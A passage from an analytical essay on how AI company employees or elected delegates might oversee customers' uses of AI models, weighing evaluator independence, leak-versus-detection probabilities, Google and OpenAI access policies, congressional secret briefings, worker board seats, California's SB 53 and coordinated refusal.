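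Outside members don't depend on the company for promotion, but somebody has to pay them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic would prefer money from a common pool or from governments. A pool would stop a company from punishing an inconvenient evaluator by ending its contract, if someone outside the company also assigned the evaluators.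 Competing companies would have to agree on how to run the pool.

Personal ties can influence people who have no financial stake. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. That goes too far, since METR published its complaint about the missing evidence, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out. Few people understand frontier AI, so a company that excluded everyone with friends at a laboratory might have few experts left. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation, says that if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement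 looks much like an internal compliance department.

Protection from dismissal would have helped Segarra more than any other remedy. It should also cover bonuses, promotions and transfers, because a company can make a job unbearable without ending it. The rules should name who hears a complaint, since Segarra lost her lawsuit without getting a ruling on what had happened. Strong protection makes it harder to remove a delegate who is lazy or who leaks, so an outside arbitrator should be able to dismiss delegates for serious misconduct. Protection from dismissal also doesn't stop a delegate from accepting a bonus, as Volkert's case shows.

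Random selection is the best defence against friendly appointments, because leaders can't know in advance whose favour to seek. It also comes closest to the example's assumption that delegates are captured independently. But the delegates may lack expertise. If one employee in ten can read a government contract properly, there is about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that none of seven randomly chosen delegates can. It would be safer to draw from all staff and give the delegates a lawyer and an engineer of their choice than to draw only from people with suitable training, because whoever defined "suitable" would regain some control over the result. Some of those selected would refuse to serve, and leaders could encourage refusals by making the work unpleasant.

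### Capturing a whole workforce

Company leaders can influence all their staff at once, even if they can't bribe thousands of people individually. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If a new contract raises the company's value by 0.5%, an employee with $400,000 in shares gains $2,000. That is too little to silence someone with strong objections, but it pushes everyone in the same direction, as the single appointer does in the seven-delegate example. The effect is larger when a dispute threatens the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The dispute had also put at risk a share sale that would have enriched many of them.

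Hiring works more slowly. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 100 would object to military work. Each year 20% of the objectors and 10% of everyone else leave, and only 5% of their replacements would object. After five years the company has about 51 objectors, without having dismissed any. Resignations in protest, such as Turner's and Liguori's, speed up the decline. Under universal access, those 51 people could still read the records and some would probably notice a disturbing contract, but they would find it much harder to persuade their colleagues to join a protest.

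Using fear of dismissal is even easier, because leaders can frighten thousands of employees by firing a few dozen, as Google did in 2024. Frightened employees may say nothing, but they still know what they have read and can act on it later, for example by declining a transfer or taking another job. If leaders capture the delegates instead, the rest of the staff may never learn that there was anything to object to. A company that wanted to know what its employees thought of a contract could have an outside body run a secret ballot, so that leaders would learn how many people objected but not who they were.

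## How much more likely a leak becomes as more people know

Leaders would find it hard to co-opt thousands of employees, but if thousands can read the records, someone will probably leak them. More readers also make it more likely that somebody notices misuse, so it makes sense to calculate the chance of a leak and the chance of catching misuse together.

Suppose *n* people have access, and each has the same probability *q* of leaking something in a given year. If they act independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Likewise, if the records contain an instance of misuse and each person independently has a probability *d* of noticing it within the year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

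The table uses two invented values, *q* = 0.0005 (one person in 2,000 leaks each year) and *d* = 0.02 (one reader in 50 notices the misuse). Seven people could be a committee, 150 could be one person from every team of 20, and 3,000 could be the whole staff.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that someone notices the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35% | 13% |
| 150 | 7% | 95% |
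| 3,000 | 78% | Nearly 100% |

Going from seven readers to 150 adds 82 percentage points to the chance of detection and only 7 to the chance of a leak. Going from 150 to 3,000 adds less than 5 points to the chance of detection and about 70 to the chance of a leak. Readers beyond the first 150 add little because detection is already likely by then, but each of them could still leak.

The best number of readers depends on what is at stake. Let *V* be the value of noticing the misuse and *C* the cost of a leak. One more reader adds *Vd*(1 − *d*)ⁿ in expected benefit and *Cq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ in expected cost, and the two are equal when

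*n* = ln(*Vd*/*Cq*) / ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*)).

If a leak does as much harm as detection does good, the best number of readers is about 190. It falls to about 70 if a leak does ten times as much harm, and rises to about 300 if it does a tenth as much. If a leak does more than 40 times as much harm, nobody should read the records, because a reader is only 40 times as likely to notice the misuse as to leak. These figures assume that there is a misuse to find. If the chance of one is only 10%, *V* shrinks to a tenth and the best number falls from about 190 to about 70.

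### Better readers and shared blind spots

Giving everyone the same *d* understates a committee's chance of noticing misuse, since full-time delegates should notice much more than occasional readers. If each of seven delegates has a 0.3 chance of noticing the misuse, the chance that at least one does is 92%. At 0.35 each, it rises to 95%, the same as for the 150 ordinary readers, while the delegates' chance of a leak stays at 0.35%. This strongly supports delegated access, provided the delegates are honest. If one executive picks all seven and has a 0.3 probability of choosing a compliant group, as in the earlier example, their chance of exposing the misuse drops from 95% to about 67%.

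Ordinary readers aren't independent either, because they all read the same records. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that someone has described the misuse so blandly that no reader could recognise it. Even 3,000 readers then have at most a 70% chance of finding it. If each person's overall chance of noticing stays at 0.02, 150 readers have a 69% chance instead of 95%, while seven still have about 13%. Large groups lose the most from a shared blind spot, but they can tolerate more carelessness. Without the blind spot, if 3,000 people each leave the reading to the others and *d*, each person's chance of noticing, falls to 0.001, the group still has a 95% chance of detection.

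Leaks also tend to cluster, because the same event can anger many people at once. Suppose *q* is 0.0001 in nine years out of ten and 0.0041 in the tenth, when the company signs a contract that many of its staff hate. The average is still 0.0005, but the yearly chance of at least one leak among 3,000 people falls from 78% to about 33%, because most of the leaks come in the bad year, when about a dozen people leak the same thing.

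### Grimes's estimate of the leak rate

The value of *q* matters more than any of these refinements, but there is little evidence about it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated a leak rate from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI.

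Grimes took the number of people who might have known each secret, *N*, and the number of years it lasted, *t*. He assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each secret was exposed. In his model, this gives a minimum yearly chance of a leak per person of 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)^(1/*N*). That is about four in a million for PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, and almost the same for the Tuskegee study, with 6,700 people and 25 years. For the FBI scandal, with 500 people and six years, it is about 245 in a million, or about 60 times as high.

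The 30,000 figure is the NSA's entire staff. Grimes knew that far fewer people would have known about PRISM, and deliberately used a high number to get a low rate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens, which makes the data close to worthless. If 300 people knew, the same formula gives a rate 100 times higher, close to the invented 0.0005.

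| Yearly leak rate per person | 7 people | 150 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 (PRISM, if 30,000 knew) | 0.003% | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 0.000245 (FBI, if 500 knew) | 0.17% | 3.6% | 52% |
| 0.0004 (PRISM, if 300 knew) | 0.29% | 6% | 71% |
| 0.0005 (invented) | 0.35% | 7% | 78% |
| 0.005 (invented) | 3.4% | 53% | Nearly 100% |

A leak from a staff of 3,000 could be very unlikely or almost certain, depending on a number nobody has measured well. A leak from a committee of seven is fairly unlikely in every row.

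Another flaw makes the estimate too high. Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, and including the ones people kept would lower the rate. He concedes this but thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that nobody can know how many secrets have never come out. Because one error makes the rate too low and another makes it too high, it isn't safe to treat even the lowest figure as a minimum.

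Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. Researchers had described the Tuskegee study openly in medical journals, while Snowden took great personal risk to reveal PRISM. Robbins points out that none of the cases involved a group of only 10 or 20 people. They are therefore a poor guide to how well a committee keeps secrets. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. The objection is a serious problem for a theory of how conspirators behave, but less so for an AI company, where most of the people reading the records would also be bystanders to any misuse.

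The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake: its curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed the equation within weeks in *Correction* (2016), and his main conclusions still held because they assumed groups of constant size. He used the corrected model again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Oddly, the model still limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, so even a secret shared by a million people would have about a 37% chance of lasting a year. At low leak rates and with a few thousand people, the model gives nearly the same answers as 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

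### What happened at Google and OpenAI

*With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) reports that for much of Google's history, employees could read nearly all internal documents, including business plans and frank project evaluations, but not users' data. Google restricted access after leaks about its work for the US military and its plans for China. In 2019 Kent Walker, then its top lawyer, warned all staff by email that they could lose their jobs for opening "need to know" documents without permission. BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees* reports that these documents were not always labeled. Walker then clarified that Google usually fired people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, privacy risks or harm to colleagues.

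In November 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut all-staff meetings to one a month. NDTV reported that he blamed a "coordinated effort" to share every meeting with outsiders. His email announcing the change also leaked, according to Engadget's *Google scales back town hall meetings following leaks* (2019).

If someone leaked every weekly meeting, there would be about 50 leaks a year. Google had just over 100,000 employees at the time, so this happens to match a *q* of 0.0005. But it's weak support for that value, since the same few people may have leaked every meeting, and it is easier to repeat an executive's remarks than to copy a contract. Google also had a motive besides leaks. Gallagher and Bergen note that its growing cloud business had to convince customers it could protect their data.

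The most serious known theft of Google's AI secrets came after this tightening. Between May 2022 and April 2023, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He was founding an AI company in China while still employed at Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them".

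In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His sentence was a day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

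Ding took technical designs that someone building a rival supercomputer could use. A list of Google's customers and what they used its technology for would have been of little use to that person, so his case is a good argument for guarding chip designs but gives little reason to hide contracts from staff.

OpenAI also tightened its internal rules mainly to protect its technology. Employees can now open only the projects they have clearance for, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder, which relays a Financial Times report from July 2025. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, for example, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and has added biometric checks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports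 that it has also increased its vetting of staff.

These changes sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Restricting what employees may read would not have prevented such training, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. But tenting does make it harder for an OpenAI employee to find out what another team is building, or for whom.

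Several recent leaks about how customers use AI came from Google, which had already restricted access. They included the terms of its Pentagon contract, the ethics review behind its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest, and the Israeli military's use of Gemini. These cases are too few to estimate *q*, particularly as nobody outside Google knows how many people could have leaked each item. But they show that a need-to-know rule can't stop leaks by people whose jobs give them access, such as the support worker who revealed the use of Gemini.

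### How the harm depends on the content

Leaking the customer list would do a different kind of damage from leaking the customers' files. The table divides the records into three types.

| What leaks | Likely harm | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, stated purposes and computing power | Embarrassment, lost contracts, hints for competitors | Explain the contract, change it or end it |
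| Customers' prompts and files | Exposure of patients, legal clients or unreleased products | Warn the people affected |
| Weaknesses in safeguards, instructions that turn off refusals, technical designs | Help for attackers and imitators | Fix a weakness, but not take back a design |

Some entries on the customer list could be as dangerous to leak as the other material. An enemy who saw a sudden jump in an army's use of computing power might infer that an operation was about to start. The company could delay showing such figures to staff, or show them only in broad ranges.

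Limiting access separately for each of the three types of information greatly reduces the expected harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak of the list does 1 unit of harm, a leak of customers' files 50, and a leak of material that helps attackers 1,000. If 3,000 people can read everything and any leak exposes all of it, the expected harm is 0.78 × 1,051, or about 820 units a year. If 3,000 people can read the list, 150 the customers' files and seven the attack material, it is about 0.8 + 3.6 + 3.5, or 8 units a year. Only a tenth of that comes from opening the list to everyone.

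Employees would learn much of what they want to know from the list, because a name and a purpose are often enough to prompt an objection. But they couldn't tell from the list whether a stated purpose was false. The smaller groups should check that by comparing the purpose with the prompts, if the company keeps them.

The leak rate probably also varies with the content. People leak technical designs for money or a new career, and disturbing contracts because their conscience troubles them. Hardly anyone wants to leak an ordinary contract with a supermarket. A company with few disturbing contracts can therefore expect fewer leaks from an open list than the average *q* would suggest.

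### Leaks that expose misuse

Some leaks help prevent misuse. Google ended Dragonfly, its censored search engine, after staff learned of it from the press. If leaders know that 3,000 people can read a contract, a 78% chance of a leak may deter them from signing one they couldn't defend in public. For that purpose, a high *q* is an advantage. Seven delegates provide almost none of this protection. If leaders have captured all seven, the chance that one will leak in a given year is only about 0.35%, and probably less.

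Google's activists often used their access to search internal systems for controversial projects and tell colleagues what they found, rather than leak it. Some called this "internal journalism". Gallagher and Bergen describe this work as integral to the campaigns against the Pentagon and China projects. Rebecca Rivers, an engineer, typed the abbreviations for the US border agency and Google's cloud platform into an intranet open to all staff. "Anyone could have stumbled onto it easily", she said.

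Google fired Rivers and three other engineers in November 2019, accusing them of systematically searching for and distributing material outside their jobs. It also accused one of them of following colleagues' calendars, which included medical appointments. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Rivers said she had never opened a document marked "need to know" or shared one with anybody who lacked access. If that is true, she did only what universal access would invite every employee to do. A company that gives all staff access should state in writing that they may search the records and discuss them with each other.

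Even so, leaks are an unreliable safeguard. The leaker decides alone, often knowing only some of the facts, and may release a customer's secrets along with the evidence of misuse. Nobody can then correct a mistake quietly. People who leak for money do nothing to stop misuse, but they add to *q* just as much as people who leak from conscience. A company can reduce the need for leaks by giving staff a lawful way to report misuse and an internal forum to argue about it, since an employee who can persuade 500 colleagues to object has less reason to call a journalist.

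### Leaks from the delegates themselves

A committee is small, but each delegate can leak everything. Delegates also see the most disturbing contracts, so their *q* may be higher than an ordinary employee's, even after careful vetting. If it were ten times higher, at 0.005, the chance that at least one of seven delegates leaks would be 3.4% a year and about 30% over ten years.

People with privileged access sometimes abuse it for private reasons. In 2010 Google fired David Barksdale, an engineer who had used his position in a technical group to get into the accounts of four minors. He read a 15-year-old's call logs and chat transcripts, according to Vice. A delegate who can open customers' prompts would have similar opportunities. The company could require two delegates to approve any search for a named person, as banks require two signatures for large payments.

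Outsiders may also attack the delegates, since a few people with access to everything make an attractive target. METR, the nonprofit whose researchers work inside Anthropic, reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

If *h* is the yearly chance of a successful break-in, the chance that the records get out through either a break-in or an insider is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *h* = 0.02 and the original *q*, the chance is 2.3% for seven delegates, nearly all of it from the break-in. Cutting the committee from seven to five would barely change this, so the company should focus on securing the delegates' computers.

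### Vetting, access logs and reading rooms

Vetting lowers *q*, but it can't make 3,000 readers as safe as seven. Halving *q* lowers the yearly chance of a leak among 3,000 people from 78% to 53%. Matching the committee's 0.35% would require cutting *q* by a factor of more than 400. Vetting also goes out of date quickly. Prosecutors said Ding began his thefts three years after joining Google, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, so a check at hiring could hardly have predicted them. Repeated checks might have found his outside job, but they would be expensive and unpleasant for a whole workforce.

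Access logs record who opened a document and when. Google logged employees' file transfers and ran a system to prevent data loss, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's first indictment of Ding. But Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google began to learn of his secret outside role only in late 2023, when it discovered that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. That was more than a year after the first uploads. Logs can help investigators after a leak, but they prevent little unless someone watches them for unusual copying.

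Access logs are more useful for tracing a leak when few people have opened the document. If seven people opened a contract before it leaked, investigators have seven suspects, and each reader knows this in advance. The log hardly narrows the search if 2,000 people opened it. The company could give every reader a slightly different copy so that a leaked page could be traced to whoever leaked it, but that won't help if the leaker only describes what the page said.

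Management can also use a log to see who is curious about military contracts. After the firings at Google, some employees were afraid to open other teams' documents in case the company punished them later, though Google called the fear unfounded. A group of programmers protested by building a tool that emailed Walker every time a participating colleague opened any document. This kind of fear lowers *d* for the whole staff. The company could have an outside body keep the log and release entries only when investigating an actual leak, so managers can't browse it.

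A read-only room, with no phones or means of copying, would work well against thefts like Ding's, since nobody can memorise 2,000 pages of chip designs. It would do little to protect a short fact like "the Israeli military uses Gemini on drone footage". But a journalist might want a document before printing the claim, so the room could still discourage some leaks.

A room with ten seats, open eight hours a day, would also need about 38 working days to give 3,000 employees one hour each. Seven delegates would fit easily, but they need to search contracts, logs and support tickets side by side, so the room would need the same tools as their desks. The company must also check who enters. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days to make it look as if he were there. A biometric check at the door would have stopped that.

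## What delegates can do when they find a misuse

The rules that keep delegates from leaking can also keep them from acting on what they find. A delegate who isn't allowed to tell anyone can still argue with the leaders who approved the misuse, refuse to work on it, or resign without explaining why. But delegates rarely work on the projects they review, so their refusal would hardly slow those projects down.

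Noticing a misuse helps only if it leads someone to stop it. Let *a* be the chance that a misuse is stopped once delegates notice it. Suppose seven honest delegates have a 95% chance of noticing a misuse but can only give advice, so *a* is 0.1. Their chance of ending the misuse is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. Making them certain to notice it would add half a percentage point, while raising *a* to 0.3 would add 19 points. Both values of *a* are invented, but a company whose delegates already read the records well has more to gain from giving them power to stop misuse than from adding readers.

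### Six powers

The table lists six powers that delegates could have, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it adds | What leaders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise leaders | Leaders can't later say they didn't know | Ignore the advice |
| Record a dissent | A dated document that others may read one day | Keep it in a closed file |
| Inform the board of directors | People who can dismiss the chief executive know | Persuade the board to back them |
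| Inform a regulator | Someone outside the company can investigate | Argue that the use is legal |
| Inform all staff | Employees can object, refuse or leave | Continue with those who stay |
| Suspend the use | The use stops | Ask whoever hears appeals to restart it |

The order of delegates' options depends partly on the misuse. A regulator may be unable to stop a contract that is legal, even if hundreds of employees would refuse to work on it. Turner's Framework relies mostly on advice and dissent, and gives staff a yearly count of overrides.

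### Secret briefings in the US Congress

Members of Congress who oversee the US intelligence agencies have long been forbidden to tell colleagues and voters what they learn. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent troops on a failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

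Congress adopted the idea that year. The president must normally report a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, to both committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may instead tell only eight people: the two parties' leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. These eight can object, but the law gives Congress no veto. They could try to cut off the money, since the Central Intelligence Agency generally has to ask Congress every year to refill the fund that pays for new operations. But they would have to tell the committees about the operation to persuade them to refuse.

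On 17 July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a secret briefing on an NSA programme that eavesdropped on US residents' international communications without court orders. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day, saying "I am neither a technician, nor an attorney" (Media Matters, 2006). The secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, and he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", according to JURIST's *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program* (2005).

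The programme continued. UPI (2005) reported that Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a secure place and released it only after the press revealed the programme in December 2005. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to The Washington Times (2005). In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself and said nobody in the briefings had objected.

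An AI company could easily avoid some of Rockefeller's difficulties by letting delegates take notes and discuss the records with their own lawyer and engineer. Delegates could also send a dated copy of each dissent to an outside arbitrator, so nobody could later dispute when they objected or what they said.

It is harder to stop leaders from deciding that a case is too sensitive for the usual readers. Most members of the Senate committee did not know about the eavesdropping (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014, *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service*). Yet the exception for eight leaders fits that programme poorly, because the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action to exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. In May 2006, five months after the press reports, the White House agreed to brief both full committees,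 which Rockefeller's letter had not achieved in more than two years.

Congress tightened the exception in 2010. The president must now give the eight leaders written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and roughly what it concerns. Within 180 days, the president must either open the notice to all committee members or give the eight leaders new reasons for restricting it. An AI company could copy this by sending each of the delegates' findings to all staff after 180 days unless leaders justified a delay in writing. It should limit the number of delays, because otherwise leaders could renew them indefinitely, as a president can.

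Telling a whole committee achieves little if none of its members can speak publicly. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law from 2001. On 26 May 2011 he warned the Senate of a "significant gap" between the public's understanding of the law and the government's, according to the Congressional Record (2011). He predicted that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. Congress still extended the law's expiring powers for four years. In a July 2013 speech, Wyden explained that Senate rules had barred him from giving specifics.

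In June 2013 Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under that law. Congress ended the practice two years later. Wyden could have described it on the Senate floor in 2011 without facing prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate. But the Senate could have removed him from the committee, and he would have lost access to later classified information. A delegate who can lose the post for speaking out has a similar reason to stay quiet.

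Defenders of the committees can reply that members kept these secrets and that Snowden, who leaked them, was an NSA contractor. Members can also change a programme in private. The NSA once collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, and according to Wyden, a 2009 briefing document for Congress said the agency's bulk collection provided "a vital capability". In *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*, Wyden and Senator Mark Udall say they spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that the email programme worked. The officials had none, and the programme ended that year.

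The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said in a speech relayed by PogoWasRight that the agency "started that debate." Whoever started it, both sides agree that the programme did too little to justify itself. Private pressure seems most likely to work in disputes like this one, where evidence can show that a programme is failing. It seems less likely to help when leaders know what a customer is doing with a model and approve of it.

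### Employees on company boards

Delegates who can't persuade the chief executive might have more success with the board of directors. In many European countries, employees elect some of the directors. German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. In larger companies, employees get half the seats, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote.

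Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a change in German law to measure how these seats affect workers. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their board seats for employees, while those founded later had to do so only if they grew past 500 employees. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so a lasting difference in wages would probably come from the board seats. As a check, the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

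Research on employee directors found no effect on wages, on how companies shared profits with workers, or on labour's share of revenue. According to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), the results rule out a wage effect above about 4%. Companies with employee directors used slightly more capital, if anything, although some economists had predicted that such directors would discourage investment.

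Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021) reviewed the evidence from across Europe in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found zero or small positive effects on both workers and companies. One reason they give is that employee directors nearly always hold a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Another is that many European companies already consult their staff informally, whether or not the law requires it.

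The review also reports that in Finland, 30% of employee directors said they could improve working conditions and 15% said they could affect wages, but fewer than 5% said they could affect strategic decisions. Worker representatives in several countries said managers decided strategy out of view and presented it to them afterwards.

None of these studies examined whether employee directors have stopped an unethical contract, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. But signing a large military customer is a strategic decision, the kind employee directors say they influence least. Delegates would therefore do well to go to the board before the company signs, while the directors can still refuse without breaking a contract.

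### Reporting to the authorities in California

If the board sides with the chief executive, delegates may want to tell a public authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who do. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) bars developers of the largest AI models from preventing or punishing certain reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

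Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with giving employees a secure channel.

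These protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model that has escaped control. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a salesperson who had read a disturbing contract would not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, so an outside expert serving as a delegate would probably not be covered either. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking.

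A company could bring its delegates under SB 53 by making the assessment of these incidents part of their job. But most of what they found would fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The border agency's scoring of people from phone records would not meet this test. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover most objections to Google's Pentagon deal. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

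Delegates could make more use of SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use to the state, normally every three months, and they may not make materially false statements about these risks. Delegates with access to internal usage records could compare them with the summaries and report a false one, even if no disaster seemed likely. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law would not protect a delegate who took the same evidence to all staff.

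### Telling enough people to refuse

Employees can refuse to support a misuse even when it is legal, but a few refusals rarely stop a project. Suppose a project needs 30 engineers, and 20 of them would object if they knew its real purpose. The company can replace up to nine engineers from other teams, so the project stops only if at least ten refuse. If fewer do, they lose their jobs and the project continues. Each objector will therefore refuse only if they think at least nine others will probably refuse too.

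If the delegates tell three of the objectors, the three can see that they are too few, and keep working.

Now suppose the delegates tell all 20 objectors, but separately and in confidence. Enough people know, but none of them knows whether the others know. An objector guesses that each of the other 19 has a 0.3 chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that at least nine of them refuse is then about 8% (the sum of C(19, *j*) × 0.3ʲ × 0.7¹⁹⁻ʲ for *j* from 9 to 19). Refusing at those odds is too risky, so the objector keeps working. If the others reason the same way, nobody refuses.

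The result changes if the delegates send one message to the whole team, with every recipient's name visible. Each objector then knows that the others have read it, and raises their guess of how likely each other objector is to refuse from 0.3 to 0.7. The chance that at least nine others will refuse rises to about 99%, so all 20 objectors refuse, even though their opinions of the project haven't changed.

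People also differ in how many others must refuse before they will. In a 1978 article on crowds, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behaviour can depend on a single member. Suppose that one of ten engineers will refuse alone, another will join after one refusal, another after two, and so on up to nine. All ten will refuse. But if the engineer who needed one refusal needs two instead, only the first will refuse. A company could also prevent the group from refusing by transferring the engineer who would have gone first.

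An outside body could collect conditional pledges. Each engineer would promise to refuse if at least nine others did, and the body would reveal the names only after ten had signed. Engineers would need legal advice first, since a joint refusal may count as a strike. A right to refuse without losing one's job would also help, because engineers would need less confidence that others would join them.

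Leaders will resist letting delegates inform all staff, since a message to thousands of employees would probably reach the press. In this example a message to 30 people is enough, although the delegates have to know who works on the project. But if AI systems let the company replace 20 of the 30 engineers, the project would continue even if every objector refused to work on it.

### Suspending the use

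If delegates can suspend a use, they don't have to wait for a board, a regulator or their colleagues to act. But if the chief executive can lift the suspension at will, delegates can do little more than delay the use and advise against it.

German works councils have a stronger power over dismissals. According to the review by Jäger and colleagues, they can veto a dismissal they consider unwarranted, and the employer must then go to a labour court to override the veto. An AI company could apply the same rule to its models. A majority of the delegates could stop a use, and leaders would have to persuade an outside arbitrator to let it restart, so they could no longer get their way by ignoring the delegates.

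A mistaken suspension could do harm, for example by cutting off a hospital. If seven honest delegates each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless use, a majority would do so only about 0.02% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because one misleading document could fool them all. The arbitrator should therefore be able to rule within a day or two when people depend on the service.

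The company also has to be able to stop the use. Google and Amazon gave up the right to do so in Project Nimbus, and a developer may be unable to shut off a model on a classified network. For such customers, delegates would need to delay the contract until it included both a right to suspend the service and a technical way to do it.

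## Whether the remaining staff would trust the delegates

In most years, delegates will probably tell their colleagues that they found no misuse, and the colleagues can't open the records to check. Delegates who searched carefully and found nothing will write much the same report as delegates whom the company's leaders control.

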